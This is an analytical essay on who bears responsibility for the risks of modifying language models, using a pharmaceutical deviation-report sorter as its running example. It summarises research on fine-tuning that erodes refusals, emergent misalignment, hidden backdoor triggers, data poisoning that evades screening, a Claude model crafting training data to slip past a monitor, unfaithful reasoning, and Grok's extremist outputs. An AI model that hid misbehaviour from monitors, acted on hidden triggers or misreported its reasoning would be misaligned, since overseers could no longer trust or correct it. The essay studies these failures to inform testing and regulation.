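The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways that 16, 17, 18, 19 or all 20 of the disagreements could go against one version. So the fine-tuning very probably did harm, and the manufacturer should be held responsible for it.

The 6 shared errors are harder to assign. They existed before the manufacturer changed anything, but the developer never promised that its model could sort deviation reports. Hacker and Holweg accept that a developer is generally not liable for risks that come only from someone else's choice of use, unless, for example, it failed to warn about a known limitation. The comparison therefore shows what caused a fault, but not whose duty it was to prevent it. If both models give instructions for making a weapon, the developer is plainly responsible, but it usually isn't if both misfile a report.

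Hacker and Holweg would also change the rule for when a modifier takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act. They keep the European Commission's one-third compute threshold but add a second trigger, a "consequence scan" of who could be hurt and how. The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and detectability. GAMP's own risk method uses the same factors. Retrieval from an ordinary company archive would normally pass the scan, while retrieval from the files of a nuclear oversight agency might not, although neither uses any training compute.

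Hacker and Holweg do not want every serious harm to trigger a model provider's duties. A maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated manual could get a worker killed, but the fault lies in the choice of documents. The model would pass its tests, because its answers would be checked against the same outdated manual. Hacker and Holweg leave such cases to negligence law and to the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

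EU product liability law already ties liability to control to some extent. A revised directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats a firm as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. The firm is liable only for defects in the part it changed.

All of this depends on someone keeping the original model. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where developers would deposit reference versions. These take up gigabytes or terabytes, which is small enough to store. If a developer deposited nothing, courts would presume that its model was at fault until the developer showed otherwise. That presumption would need new legislation, but it would put the burden on the only party that can always preserve the evidence.

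### What the law now requires of developers

The AI Act has two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 53, nearly all providers must document how they trained and tested the model and give information to firms that build on it. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The act defines systemic risk by the harm the most capable models could do to public health, safety or society at large, and the definition does not depend on any customer's purpose.

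The Commission can already fine these providers, while the rules for high-risk systems are still postponed, so Europe has in effect started by regulating the developers.

In the United States, the states have acted first. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the California bill, which lost some of its safety and liability provisions before it passed.

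Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out the terms of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework.

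| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documentation, and information for firms downstream | Enforceable with fines |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Also evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Enforceable with fines |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers in California | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports | In force |
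| RAISE Act | Frontier developers in New York | Transparency and incident reports. The largest must also register and publish a safety framework | Registration open, in force from 1 January 2027 |

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

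Under the RAISE Act, a model poses a "catastrophic risk" if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model might do so by giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The law doesn't specify what task the model is for, so a GMP inspector would find almost nothing in this definition to inspect.

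These laws do less for a deployer that needs information. New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a drug manufacturer could not use that law to find out that the model behind its sorter had caused an incident elsewhere. Of the duties in the table, only Article 53's is specifically meant to inform firms that build on a model, but Reed and colleagues note that the information it provides is generic. The compute thresholds may also miss capable models. Hacker and Holweg warn that newer training methods, such as distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), could soon make high thresholds obsolete.

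### What developers cannot foresee or control

A developer can document known biases in its training data, but Reed and colleagues doubt that it could predict how the risks differ between a bank using the model in Frankfurt and one using it in London. A duty to foresee every use would be impossible to meet, and developers would probably respond with long lists of warnings that nobody reads.

View three does not need such a duty, because a developer can test whether its model helps people make weapons without knowing anything about its customers. It can also try out likely modifications before release, by fine-tuning the model or giving it tools, and leave a safety margin for the ones it did not try. Williams and colleagues call these margins "buffers". But the developer has to guess how large they should be, and has a reason to guess low if it is eager to release the model.

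Developers might also restrict modification too much. A developer that is held responsible for misuse but earns little from any one specialised application has good reason to forbid such applications. Drug companies are particularly exposed to these restrictions. Williams and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between data related to biological weapons and ordinary biological data, so a filter on fine-tuning data might reject a plant's contamination reports. To apply the filter, the developer would also have to inspect its customers' data, which for drug companies means confidential production records.

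Developers could follow the explosives rules and check the buyer instead of refusing the sale. A licensed drug manufacturer is easier to check than a two-person start-up with no track record, so vetting favours established firms. It also lets developers decide which applications get built. Clear rules on whom developers must serve can reduce these problems but not remove them.

Open weights are the hardest case, because the developer can no longer vet users, monitor them or cut them off. Under view three, duties pass with control to whoever downloads the model. That works for a manufacturer that runs an open-weight sorter on its own machines, but not for an anonymous person who wants to remove the safeguards. The manufacturer has a quality unit, and Williams and colleagues think that someone with access to the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of a modification than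 a customer of a hosted service.

The release decision is therefore the last point at which anyone can influence every copy. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers release models in stages, or keep the weights private and offer controlled access. But if the weights are private, a manufacturer that poses no danger to anyone can't run the model in-house to process its reports.

Williams and colleagues would consider exempting modifiers if the developer had shown that the original model could not pose an unacceptable risk even with its safeguards removed. This evidence would apply to every deployment, including those the developer does not know about. But it is easiest to produce for weak models, and the manufacturer could not use it to estimate how many contaminated tanks its sorter will miss.

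## Does the amount of modification predict the change in risk?

Under view one, a company can do less assurance work when it has changed less. That is safe only if small changes have small effects and those effects stay close to what the company changed.

Ordinary software often meets both conditions, because programmers build it in modules. When a laboratory sets its LIMS to report three decimal places instead of two, the setting feeds the function that prints results. The log-in screen runs different code, so it usually doesn't need retesting. A one-character typo can still crash a program, but engineers can normally trace which modules depend on the one that changed and list what to retest.

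Nobody can draw up such a list for a language model. The same weights produce its sorting of deviation reports, its Danish and its refusal to help with a nerve agent. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe fine-tuning as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises this sum:

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

θ stands for the original weights. For each training example *i*, sᵢ is the system prompt, uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the answer the model should learn, while p is the probability the model gives to that answer. The sum covers only the training examples. If the manufacturer trains on 20,000 deviation reports, no term gets worse when the model becomes more willing to help a poisoner, so nothing in the training prevents that change.

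The same training can also have very different effects on two models that produce identical outputs. For example, a toy model that multiplies its input by two weights, *u* and *v*, returns an input of 1 unchanged both when *u* = *v* = 1 and when *u* = 100 and *v* = 0.01. One training step that pushes this output up, at a learning rate of 0.01, adds 0.01*v* to *u* and 0.01*u* to *v*. The first version's output rises from 1 to 1.02, and the second's from 1 to 101.

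*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) uses a matrix version of this trick to prove that no test of a model's outputs can guarantee how it will behave after its next update. Its experiments include a model that became misaligned after a single harmless training step. The researchers had to build in that fragility and do not claim that ordinary training produces it.

### Fine-tuning and refusals

The best-known experiments date from 2023 and used models that developers have since replaced. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat 330 harmful instructions covering 11 prohibited uses, both before and after fine-tuning them. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score.

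| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, everyday instructions with answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(Each model's starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which is itself a small sign that prompts matter.)

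Training on ten harmful examples, which cost under $0.20, did more damage than a full pass through Alpaca, a far larger dataset. Ranking these cases by amount of training would therefore put them in the wrong order. The datasets in the lower half of the table are more worrying for a drug manufacturer, because the people who compile and use them mean no harm. Further passes through Alpaca did not necessarily make GPT-3.5 less safe. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made Llama-2 less safe, although neither adds to the amount of computing.

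Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, ran a much larger test on newer models. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each run used 1,600 examples from one of five ordinary datasets and was repeated with three random seeds. These runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Further runs trained all the weights of two models, bringing the total to 138 fine-tuned models. Cao and colleagues gave each one 288 harmful requests and counted its refusals as weakened if its compliance rate was at least 10 percentage points higher than the original model's. Refusals had weakened in 84 of the 138 models.

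Every run used the same LoRA recipe, so the size of the modification cannot explain the differences in compliance. Most came from the kind of fine-tuning data. On the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. School mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the same number of examples each time, it complied with between 0.3% and 59%, depending on the run.

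Narrow task data, the kind a deviation sorter trains on, is not always safe. The mathematics problems raised compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on the same problems, and one of its two models was Llama-3.1-8B, which had kept its refusals under Cao and colleagues' recipe. Results also vary with the random seed. Three runs with the same model and data typically differed by 5 points and in one case by 26. In 4 of 40 combinations, some seeds crossed the 10-point line while others did not, so a company could follow its approved procedure twice and get one model that passes and one that fails.

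One result does favour view one. On the same three instruction datasets, training all the weights led models to comply with more harmful requests than LoRA did. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 54% to 84% of them after full training and 34% to 59% after LoRA, while Qwen3-8B complied with 41% to 71% and 23% to 34%. The two methods used different learning rates, so the number of trained weights may not be the cause, but this is still the best evidence here that the amount of modification matters. Neither the GAMP mapping nor the European Commission's compute threshold would distinguish the two methods, because the mapping puts both in category 5 and both fall far below the threshold.

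Cao and colleagues also looked for a better measure inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last position before the answer begins, the gap it measured between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction no longer led to a refusal.

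The shrinkage tracked the rise in compliance closely, with a rank correlation of −0.87, so this measure of modification does predict a change in risk, at least for refusals. But a company needs the model's weights to take the measurement, and once it has a fine-tuned model, it could simply test that model on the 288 requests. The probe may be more useful during training. In the runs that ended badly, the gap had already halved after 25 of the 200 steps, when compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

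### Narrow training with broad effects

A sorter that reads only deviation reports may never need to refuse anything, so the manufacturer should worry more about emergent misalignment, an effect named by Betley and colleagues. In 2025, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and the model then gave "stereotypically malicious" answers to prompts unrelated to code, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that their matched controls did not show the effect, which suggests that it came from the content of the data and not the amount.

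*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) suggests why training on code can affect a model's behavior so widely. It compared a model that had learned to behave badly in general with one that had learned to do so only on the training topic. The general version fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbance, so training tends to produce it. Soligo and colleagues produced the narrow version by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Ordinary fine-tuning does not include this penalty.

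The effect is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations on a test question, recorded before fine-tuning, partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the change in risk is partly predictable, but not that the amount of modification predicts it.

Training on harmless data can also have broad effects. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, GPT-4.1 took on a broad 19th-century persona after training on 208 bird names no longer in use. If a plant trains its sorter on reports from the 1990s, the sorter could conceivably learn the attitudes of that decade along with the fault categories.

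Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict such failures before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested for 16 failure modes, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A sycophantic sorter might accept that a leak is minor because a supervisor described it that way. Fine-tuning made the failure clearly worse in about 22% of the cases they held back for testing. This figure doesn't estimate the risk from ordinary fine-tuning, because they had planted bad behaviour in many of the datasets. The datasets an AI auditor examined had 1,000 rows each, yet the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in results than the choice of model or failure mode.

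Their best forecaster had an AI system read the training data and rate how strongly and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combined those ratings with how often each failure occurs in general and how prone the original model was to it. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the forecast was right 69.7% of the time. Leading models asked directly for a forecast did much worse, and some did no better than guessing. The content of the training data therefore predicts the change in risk better than the amount does, but forecasts that are wrong about 30% of the time cannot replace testing.

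### Data that passes inspection

Two papers from late 2026 make it harder to rely on inspecting the training data. In one of them, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that would misalign a small research model while getting past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment was one-sided by design, nobody deployed the resulting models, and screening is only one of several defences. An honest manufacturer is also not trying to beat its own monitor. Still, data that passes screening can teach a model something the screening did not detect.

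Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean examples to "poisoned" ones can strengthen the poisoned behaviour. The poisoned examples all shared a trigger, such as the user name Michael, and the clean examples were of the same task but lacked it. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were 5,000 lists of numbers from a model instructed to answer in German, though the lists contained no German. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When 100,000 clean lists were added, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones led to German answers at most 4% of the time.

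The researchers also tested a harmful trait. Developers sometimes use inoculation prompting, in which they train a model on examples of cheating under a system prompt that openly asks for it, so that the model associates cheating with that prompt and behaves well without it. After training on only the cheating examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, about the same as before training. When it was trained on a set of the same size in which four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under an ordinary prompt did not change.

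Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, and the model tends to associate the trait with the task. The trait therefore doesn't appear on the test questions, which involve a different task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the trait breaks that association, so the model associates the trait with the trigger instead.

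This is a problem for any rule based on the amount of modification. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the share of German answers rose from zero with clean data to a peak of 59% when 30% of the data was poisoned, then fell back to zero when all of it was poisoned. The result also matters for the Commission's guidelines, which leave open whether to add up a series of small modifications, because two datasets can each pass a company's tests alone but fail in combination. Something similar could happen by accident at the drug plant. Suppose the night supervisor's careless reports all carry the header of one building, and the manufacturer later adds well-labelled reports from everywhere else. The sorter could become excellent overall but learn to apply a looser standard to that building's reports. No one has run this experiment, but a test that reported only average accuracy would hide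 such a result.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

View one places a system prompt below fine-tuning, and the Commission's compute threshold does not count prompts or scaffolds. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared such enhancements with training by estimating their "compute-equivalent gain", the amount of extra training compute that would have improved a model's performance as much. They reviewed published results for tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and generated training data. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. These estimates are rough and depend on the task, so they should not be multiplied together. Still, a modifier has to add a third of the original compute to become a provider,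 and could get a much larger effect from software that the threshold does not count.

Newer measurements are consistent with this. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers kept the model the same and changed only the harness (another word for a scaffold). The system completed between 20% and 80% of the tasks on an 89-task benchmark, depending on the harness.

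In their own test, Riegler and colleagues built a tool for finding security flaws around a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters. The tool found all nine weaknesses they had planted in a program. Without the hand-built scaffold, the model found none that a crash could confirm, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. Most of the ability evidently came from the scaffold. A regulator who examined only the model would have found almost none of that ability, and one who attributed the full result to the model would have restricted the model instead of the scaffold.

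They conclude that capability belongs to the model, the scaffold and the test together. They would give the duty to assess it to the party that has control over the system, influences how it behaves and is able to anticipate the results. For a tool like theirs, that party is the scaffold's builder. This is close to view three, but it also partly supports view one, since building a scaffold is a kind of modification. They note that the AI Act's roles (provider, deployer, importer and distributor) do not clearly cover scaffold builders.

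A tiny change can also do great harm. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". By xAI's account, an update to code upstream of the chatbot had added outdated instructions to the model's input. The company removed and varied the instructions to find the lines at fault. One described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others directed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human, so it repeated extremist views when replying to extremist posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off.

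xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* quotes. The full statement, which the site *groks instructies* reproduces, adds that the fault affected no other service running on a Grok model. If so, the other services amount to a control group with the same technology and different instructions. This is the company's own account of its own failure, and "independent" may be too strong, because another model might have ignored the same lines. But on any measure of size, a few sentences of text would have counted as one of the smallest changes xAI made that year.

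The statement also describes xAI's usual tests, first of the model alone and then of the chatbot with its system prompt and tools. It does not specify whether this update went through them. After deleting the instructions, xAI replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the problem to confirm that it was fixed. A very similar test a day earlier would probably have caught the problem.

### Fine-tunes that did no damage, and partial repairs

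Fine-tuning is not inherently dangerous. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, 54 of the 138 models kept their refusals, and some refused slightly more than before. Fine-tuning can also be used to make a model safer. AI agents working as researchers at Anthropic used further training to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, while preserving the models' capabilities. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. A rule that treats every change to the weights as an increase in risk would discourage this kind of work.

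A modifier can also reduce the loss of safety. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of proper refusals into the training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 100 of them to 100 harmful examples cut the rate of worst-scored answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 500 to the Alpaca dataset cut it from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 lowered it no further. In every case the model remained less safe than the original. During training, *RefusalGuard* protects the internal structure that produces refusals. On the mathematics problems, it kept much more of the original safety than plain LoRA did, and the model's performance at mathematics stayed competitive.

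Other methods screen the training data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) scores training examples by how far they push the weights in directions linked to unsafe behaviour, because harmless-looking examples get past ordinary filters. Chen and colleagues used their method to flag and remove examples from UltraChat, a real training set. The resulting models did better on multiple-choice tests of alignment in most cases, but showed little advantage over models trained on the full set when audited through conversation.

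Other work also reports gaps between two tests of the same models. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026) lists data mixing, extra training on good behaviour and inoculation prompting as methods that suppress emergent misalignment on standard evaluations. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with inoculation prompting still misbehaved on prompts resembling those used in training. A repair can therefore work, but only in the situations that someone thought to test.

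Ordinary before-and-after tests caught the unintended damage. A few hundred requests were enough in the 2023 models and again in 2026, even though Cao and colleagues' training data contained nothing that a reviewer would have removed. The researchers were testing models they had trained for the purpose, so the results show that the tests work but not whether deployers run them.

### A trigger based on measured behaviour

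Training compute and the number of training examples are the worst measures of a modification for predicting the change in risk. The share of weights trained may help a little. The kind of data helps more, as does whether the change gives the model new tools or instructions. These measures are reasonable grounds for deciding how thoroughly to assess a modified system, but deciding whether to assess it at all requires a test of how it behaves.

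A rule could therefore require reassessment when measured behaviour changes, whatever the cause. Chen and colleagues used a similar test to decide which of their models had got worse. The change had to be statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

The deviation sorter shows why a rule needs both. Suppose the manufacturer keeps a fixed set of 300 past reports and runs them through the sorter before and after each change, with the prompt, documents and tools that staff will actually use. If *k* answers get worse and none gets better, the probability of so one-sided a result by chance is:

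2 × (1/2)^k

This falls below 5% at *k* = 6, or 2% of the reports. With 3,000 reports, six would still be enough, though that is only 0.2%, so without the second condition a large test would flag trivial changes. To estimate harmless drift, the manufacturer can reword its prompt without changing the meaning, or repeat a fine-tune with another seed, and measure how far the scores move.

For a drug plant, though, the floor for the most serious errors should come from the harm a miss could do, as in GAMP's and the FDA's risk methods, rather than from harmless drift. That floor might be a single report. Six missed contaminations in 300 reports are not acceptable just because the sorter's results always vary that much.

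The comparison also has to go back to the version the company originally validated. If each change may worsen the score by up to 5 points against the version before it, ten changes that cost 3 points each will all pass, and the sorter will have lost 30 points. A second test set should cover behaviour outside the task, such as refusals and sycophancy. The rule might then work like this:

| Result against the validated version | What the company does |
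|---|---|
| No significant change | Records the test and uses the new version |
| Significant, but below the floor | Also reads the answers that got worse, looking for a pattern such as one site or language |
| Above the floor on the task | Validates the system for its use again |
| Above the floor on refusals or other general behaviour | Withholds the new version until someone has repaired it or shown that the change is acceptable |

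Such a rule would also close the gap that the word "knowingly" leaves in Williams and colleagues' proposal, because a manufacturer that had to run the second test set would know the results.

The test's weak point is behaviour that appears only under conditions it leaves out. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a hidden trigger. In the ordinary test, it gave the worst-scored answers to 4.2% of harmful instructions, not far above the original model's 1.8%. With the trigger present, the figure was 63.3%. An honest company can reduce this danger by testing separately with features that distinguish parts of its training data, such as site names, report headers and the system prompt it trained with. Such testing will not stop someone who plants a trigger and keeps it secret, so it cannot replace control over who may modify the model.

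The scoring needs checking too. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 attacks on each of two models and had other models judge the results. These automated judgements counted 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but when one of the researchers read those answers, none contained usable harmful content. Many were well-structured refusals that had been misclassified as compliance. For GPT-4o, the same researcher confirmed harm in 45.8% of all attacks. No second reader checked these findings, although automated graders using a published rubric found a gap between the two models in the same direction. A company that let a model do all the scoring could revalidate a sorter unnecessarily, so a person should read the answers that triggered an alarm before the company acts on it.

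## Can a deployer rely on the developer's evidence?

Under view one, a deployer saves work by reusing tests that the developer has run. Draft Annex 11 would allow this for ordinary software under certain conditions, and EMA sets similar conditions for clinical trials. A trial sponsor must have assessed the vendor's work and found it adequate, and must be able to give inspectors access to the documents. The evidence therefore must be open to examination and concern something the company needs to show.

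### What each kind of supplier hands over

| What the customer looks for | Supplier of laboratory software | Developer of a hosted language model |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Usually admits the customer's auditors | Usually offers reports by outside auditors instead |
| Development records | Specifications, code reviews and test records, shown during the audit | A public summary of the training, with little about the data |
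| Test results | Results for each standard function | A system card with results on general tasks and hazards |
| Certificates | Often for software quality management | Mostly for information security, sometimes for AI management |
| Contract | Can include audit rights and help during inspections | Standard terms that leave evaluation to the customer |

These are generalisations, and a large customer may negotiate more, though small ones seldom can. The big cloud companies, which also sell access to language models, generally refuse individual audits because they have too many customers to let each one carry out its own.

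An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an auditor examined how the developer manages information security, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does the same for its management of AI. Neither audit measures how often a model gives wrong answers. A developer could hold both certificates, keep its service running 99.9% of the time, and still sell a model that classifies residue in a tank as a "paperwork error".

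The EU AI Act does not include test results in the documentation that a developer must give firms that build on its model (Annex XII). It lists them in Annex XI, among the documents that developers of systemic-risk models must keep for the authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice turns these lists into a standard form. Its signatories also promise to answer downstream firms' requests for further information, normally within 14 days, so a manufacturer that builds on a signatory's model should at least ask for the test results.

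### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
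| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The fall in scores overstates how much less companies disclose, because the 2025 edition changed many of the questions and added companies that had never taken part. But part of the fall does reflect reduced disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

A drug company's auditor might ask several of these questions, including whether the developer keeps a change log, whether it publishes the code and prompts behind its test results, and whether it discloses the quantization of the model it serves, meaning how far it has rounded the weights to save computing. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* that a model can look harmless at full precision and behave differently once quantized. If the developer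 serves a quantized model, a test report on the full-precision version might not describe what customers receive.

Companies disclose least about their training data, their computing and how people use their models. They publish many evaluations, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them. Companies that signed the code of practice score slightly higher, mostly because they disclose more about matters such as usage policies. This information is more useful to a deployer's lawyers than to its testers.

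The index measures public disclosure, not how good a model is, and a customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* has the same limit. It turns developers' model cards into trading cards so that readers can compare the safety evidence and spot gaps, but it can't fill them.

The missing information is also what an auditor of ordinary software would want first. Batzolis and colleagues sorted the requirements of the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and an American risk framework by the stage of a model's life they apply to. Requirements that produce evidence, such as logging and reporting, apply mostly to distribution and use. The most important choices, such as which data to train on and how to align the model, come earlier, where regulators see least. Batzolis and colleagues analyzed documents and did not measure what companies do, but their findings agree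 with the index.

### Test cases that the model may have seen

Draft Annex 22 requires test data that nobody used in developing the model. The data must stay in a controlled repository with logged access and no copies elsewhere. A language model's customer cannot prove that the developer never used the test data, so, as Drapeau objects, the customer cannot tell whether the tests measure generalisation or recall.

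If the model has seen a share *q* of the serious test reports and gets all of those right, and it misses a share *m* of reports it has not seen, the test will show:

measured miss rate = (1 − q) × m

If *q* is 50% and *m* is 6%, the measured rate is 3%. The sorter would appear to do better than staff who miss 4%, but it would do worse in use.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) reports signs of such recall on SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks taken from public software projects. The researchers gave models only the description of a fault, without the code, and asked which file contained the fault. Models named the right file in up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks, but in no more than 53% of tasks from projects outside the benchmark. Part of the gap may arise because file names are easier to guess in famous projects, but memory probably explains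 some of it.

A developer could settle much of this by searching its own training data for the test questions and publishing the overlap. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index does so adequately.

Leakage of test material into training data is a worse problem for the developer's published scores than for the manufacturer's own test. A plant's deviation reports are confidential and were never posted on the web. They could still have leaked into training if staff pasted them into a chatbot whose terms allow training on user input, or if a regulator quoted them in a public letter, but a manufacturer can judge how likely that is. The plant also keeps writing new reports, so the manufacturer can test a model on deviations that happened after its release, which cannot be in its training data.

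The drawback is that a plant with ten serious reports a month would need more than seven months to collect the 74 required to show a miss rate below 4%. Meanwhile, the manufacturer can rewrite old reports with different equipment, dates and causes, have an expert confirm the correct category for each, and run both versions through the sorter. If the sorter does clearly better on the originals, it may have memorized them.

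Newly written tests also become less useful as they are used. When the manufacturer sends them to a hosted model, a copy reaches the developer's servers, which on a strict reading already breaks the draft's rule about copies. The contract should therefore forbid the developer from keeping the tests or training on them, and the manufacturer should hold back some reports for a single final test.

### Benchmarks that match no requirement

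Even a perfectly clean benchmark may not provide evidence for every requirement in the manufacturer's traceability matrix. The sorter might be required to use only the permitted categories, and Anthropic's finding that its model ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier ones would be weak evidence that it will. The sorter must also miss fewer than 4% of serious reports, and no score for mathematics, coding or general knowledge would show that it does.

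Some benchmarks don't measure the ability named in their titles. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, and many claimed to measure something like "reasoning" without a settled definition of it. An inspector would be unlikely to accept a laboratory instrument validated this way.

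The remedy is for the manufacturer to write a test for each requirement and use the developer's results as background for choosing which models to try. Drug companies could share the cost, and pooling their reports would let them rule out lower miss rates. A company with 30 serious reports and no misses can rule out only miss rates above 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Ten such companies pooling 300 reports could rule out rates above 1%. They would have to agree on what counts as serious, and each would still need to check that its own reports resemble the pool. An industry body could hold the reports privately and test each new model on them, which would also keep the answers out of the next model's training data.

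### Asking the model why

Draft Annex 22 suggests two methods, SHAP and LIME, for recording which input features led to each classification. LIME fits a simple model around one prediction to approximate the larger model's behavior there. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributed, using Shapley values from game theory. Calculating these exactly means running the model on every subset of the features. That is 2^10 (1,024) runs for a classifier with 10 features and 2^500 for a report of 500 tokens, so practical tools sample some of the subsets. The result might show that the words "residue" and "tank" counted most, which is of some use but leaves out how the model combined them.

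Asking the model for its reasons is much easier, and the answer reads far better, but it may not be true. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The hints were artificial, and both developers have since released newer models. But a deviation report is full of similar hints, such as the name of the supervisor who thinks the leak is minor.

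Drapeau argues that a plausible story can be worse for a regulator than no story if it creates confidence the evidence does not support.

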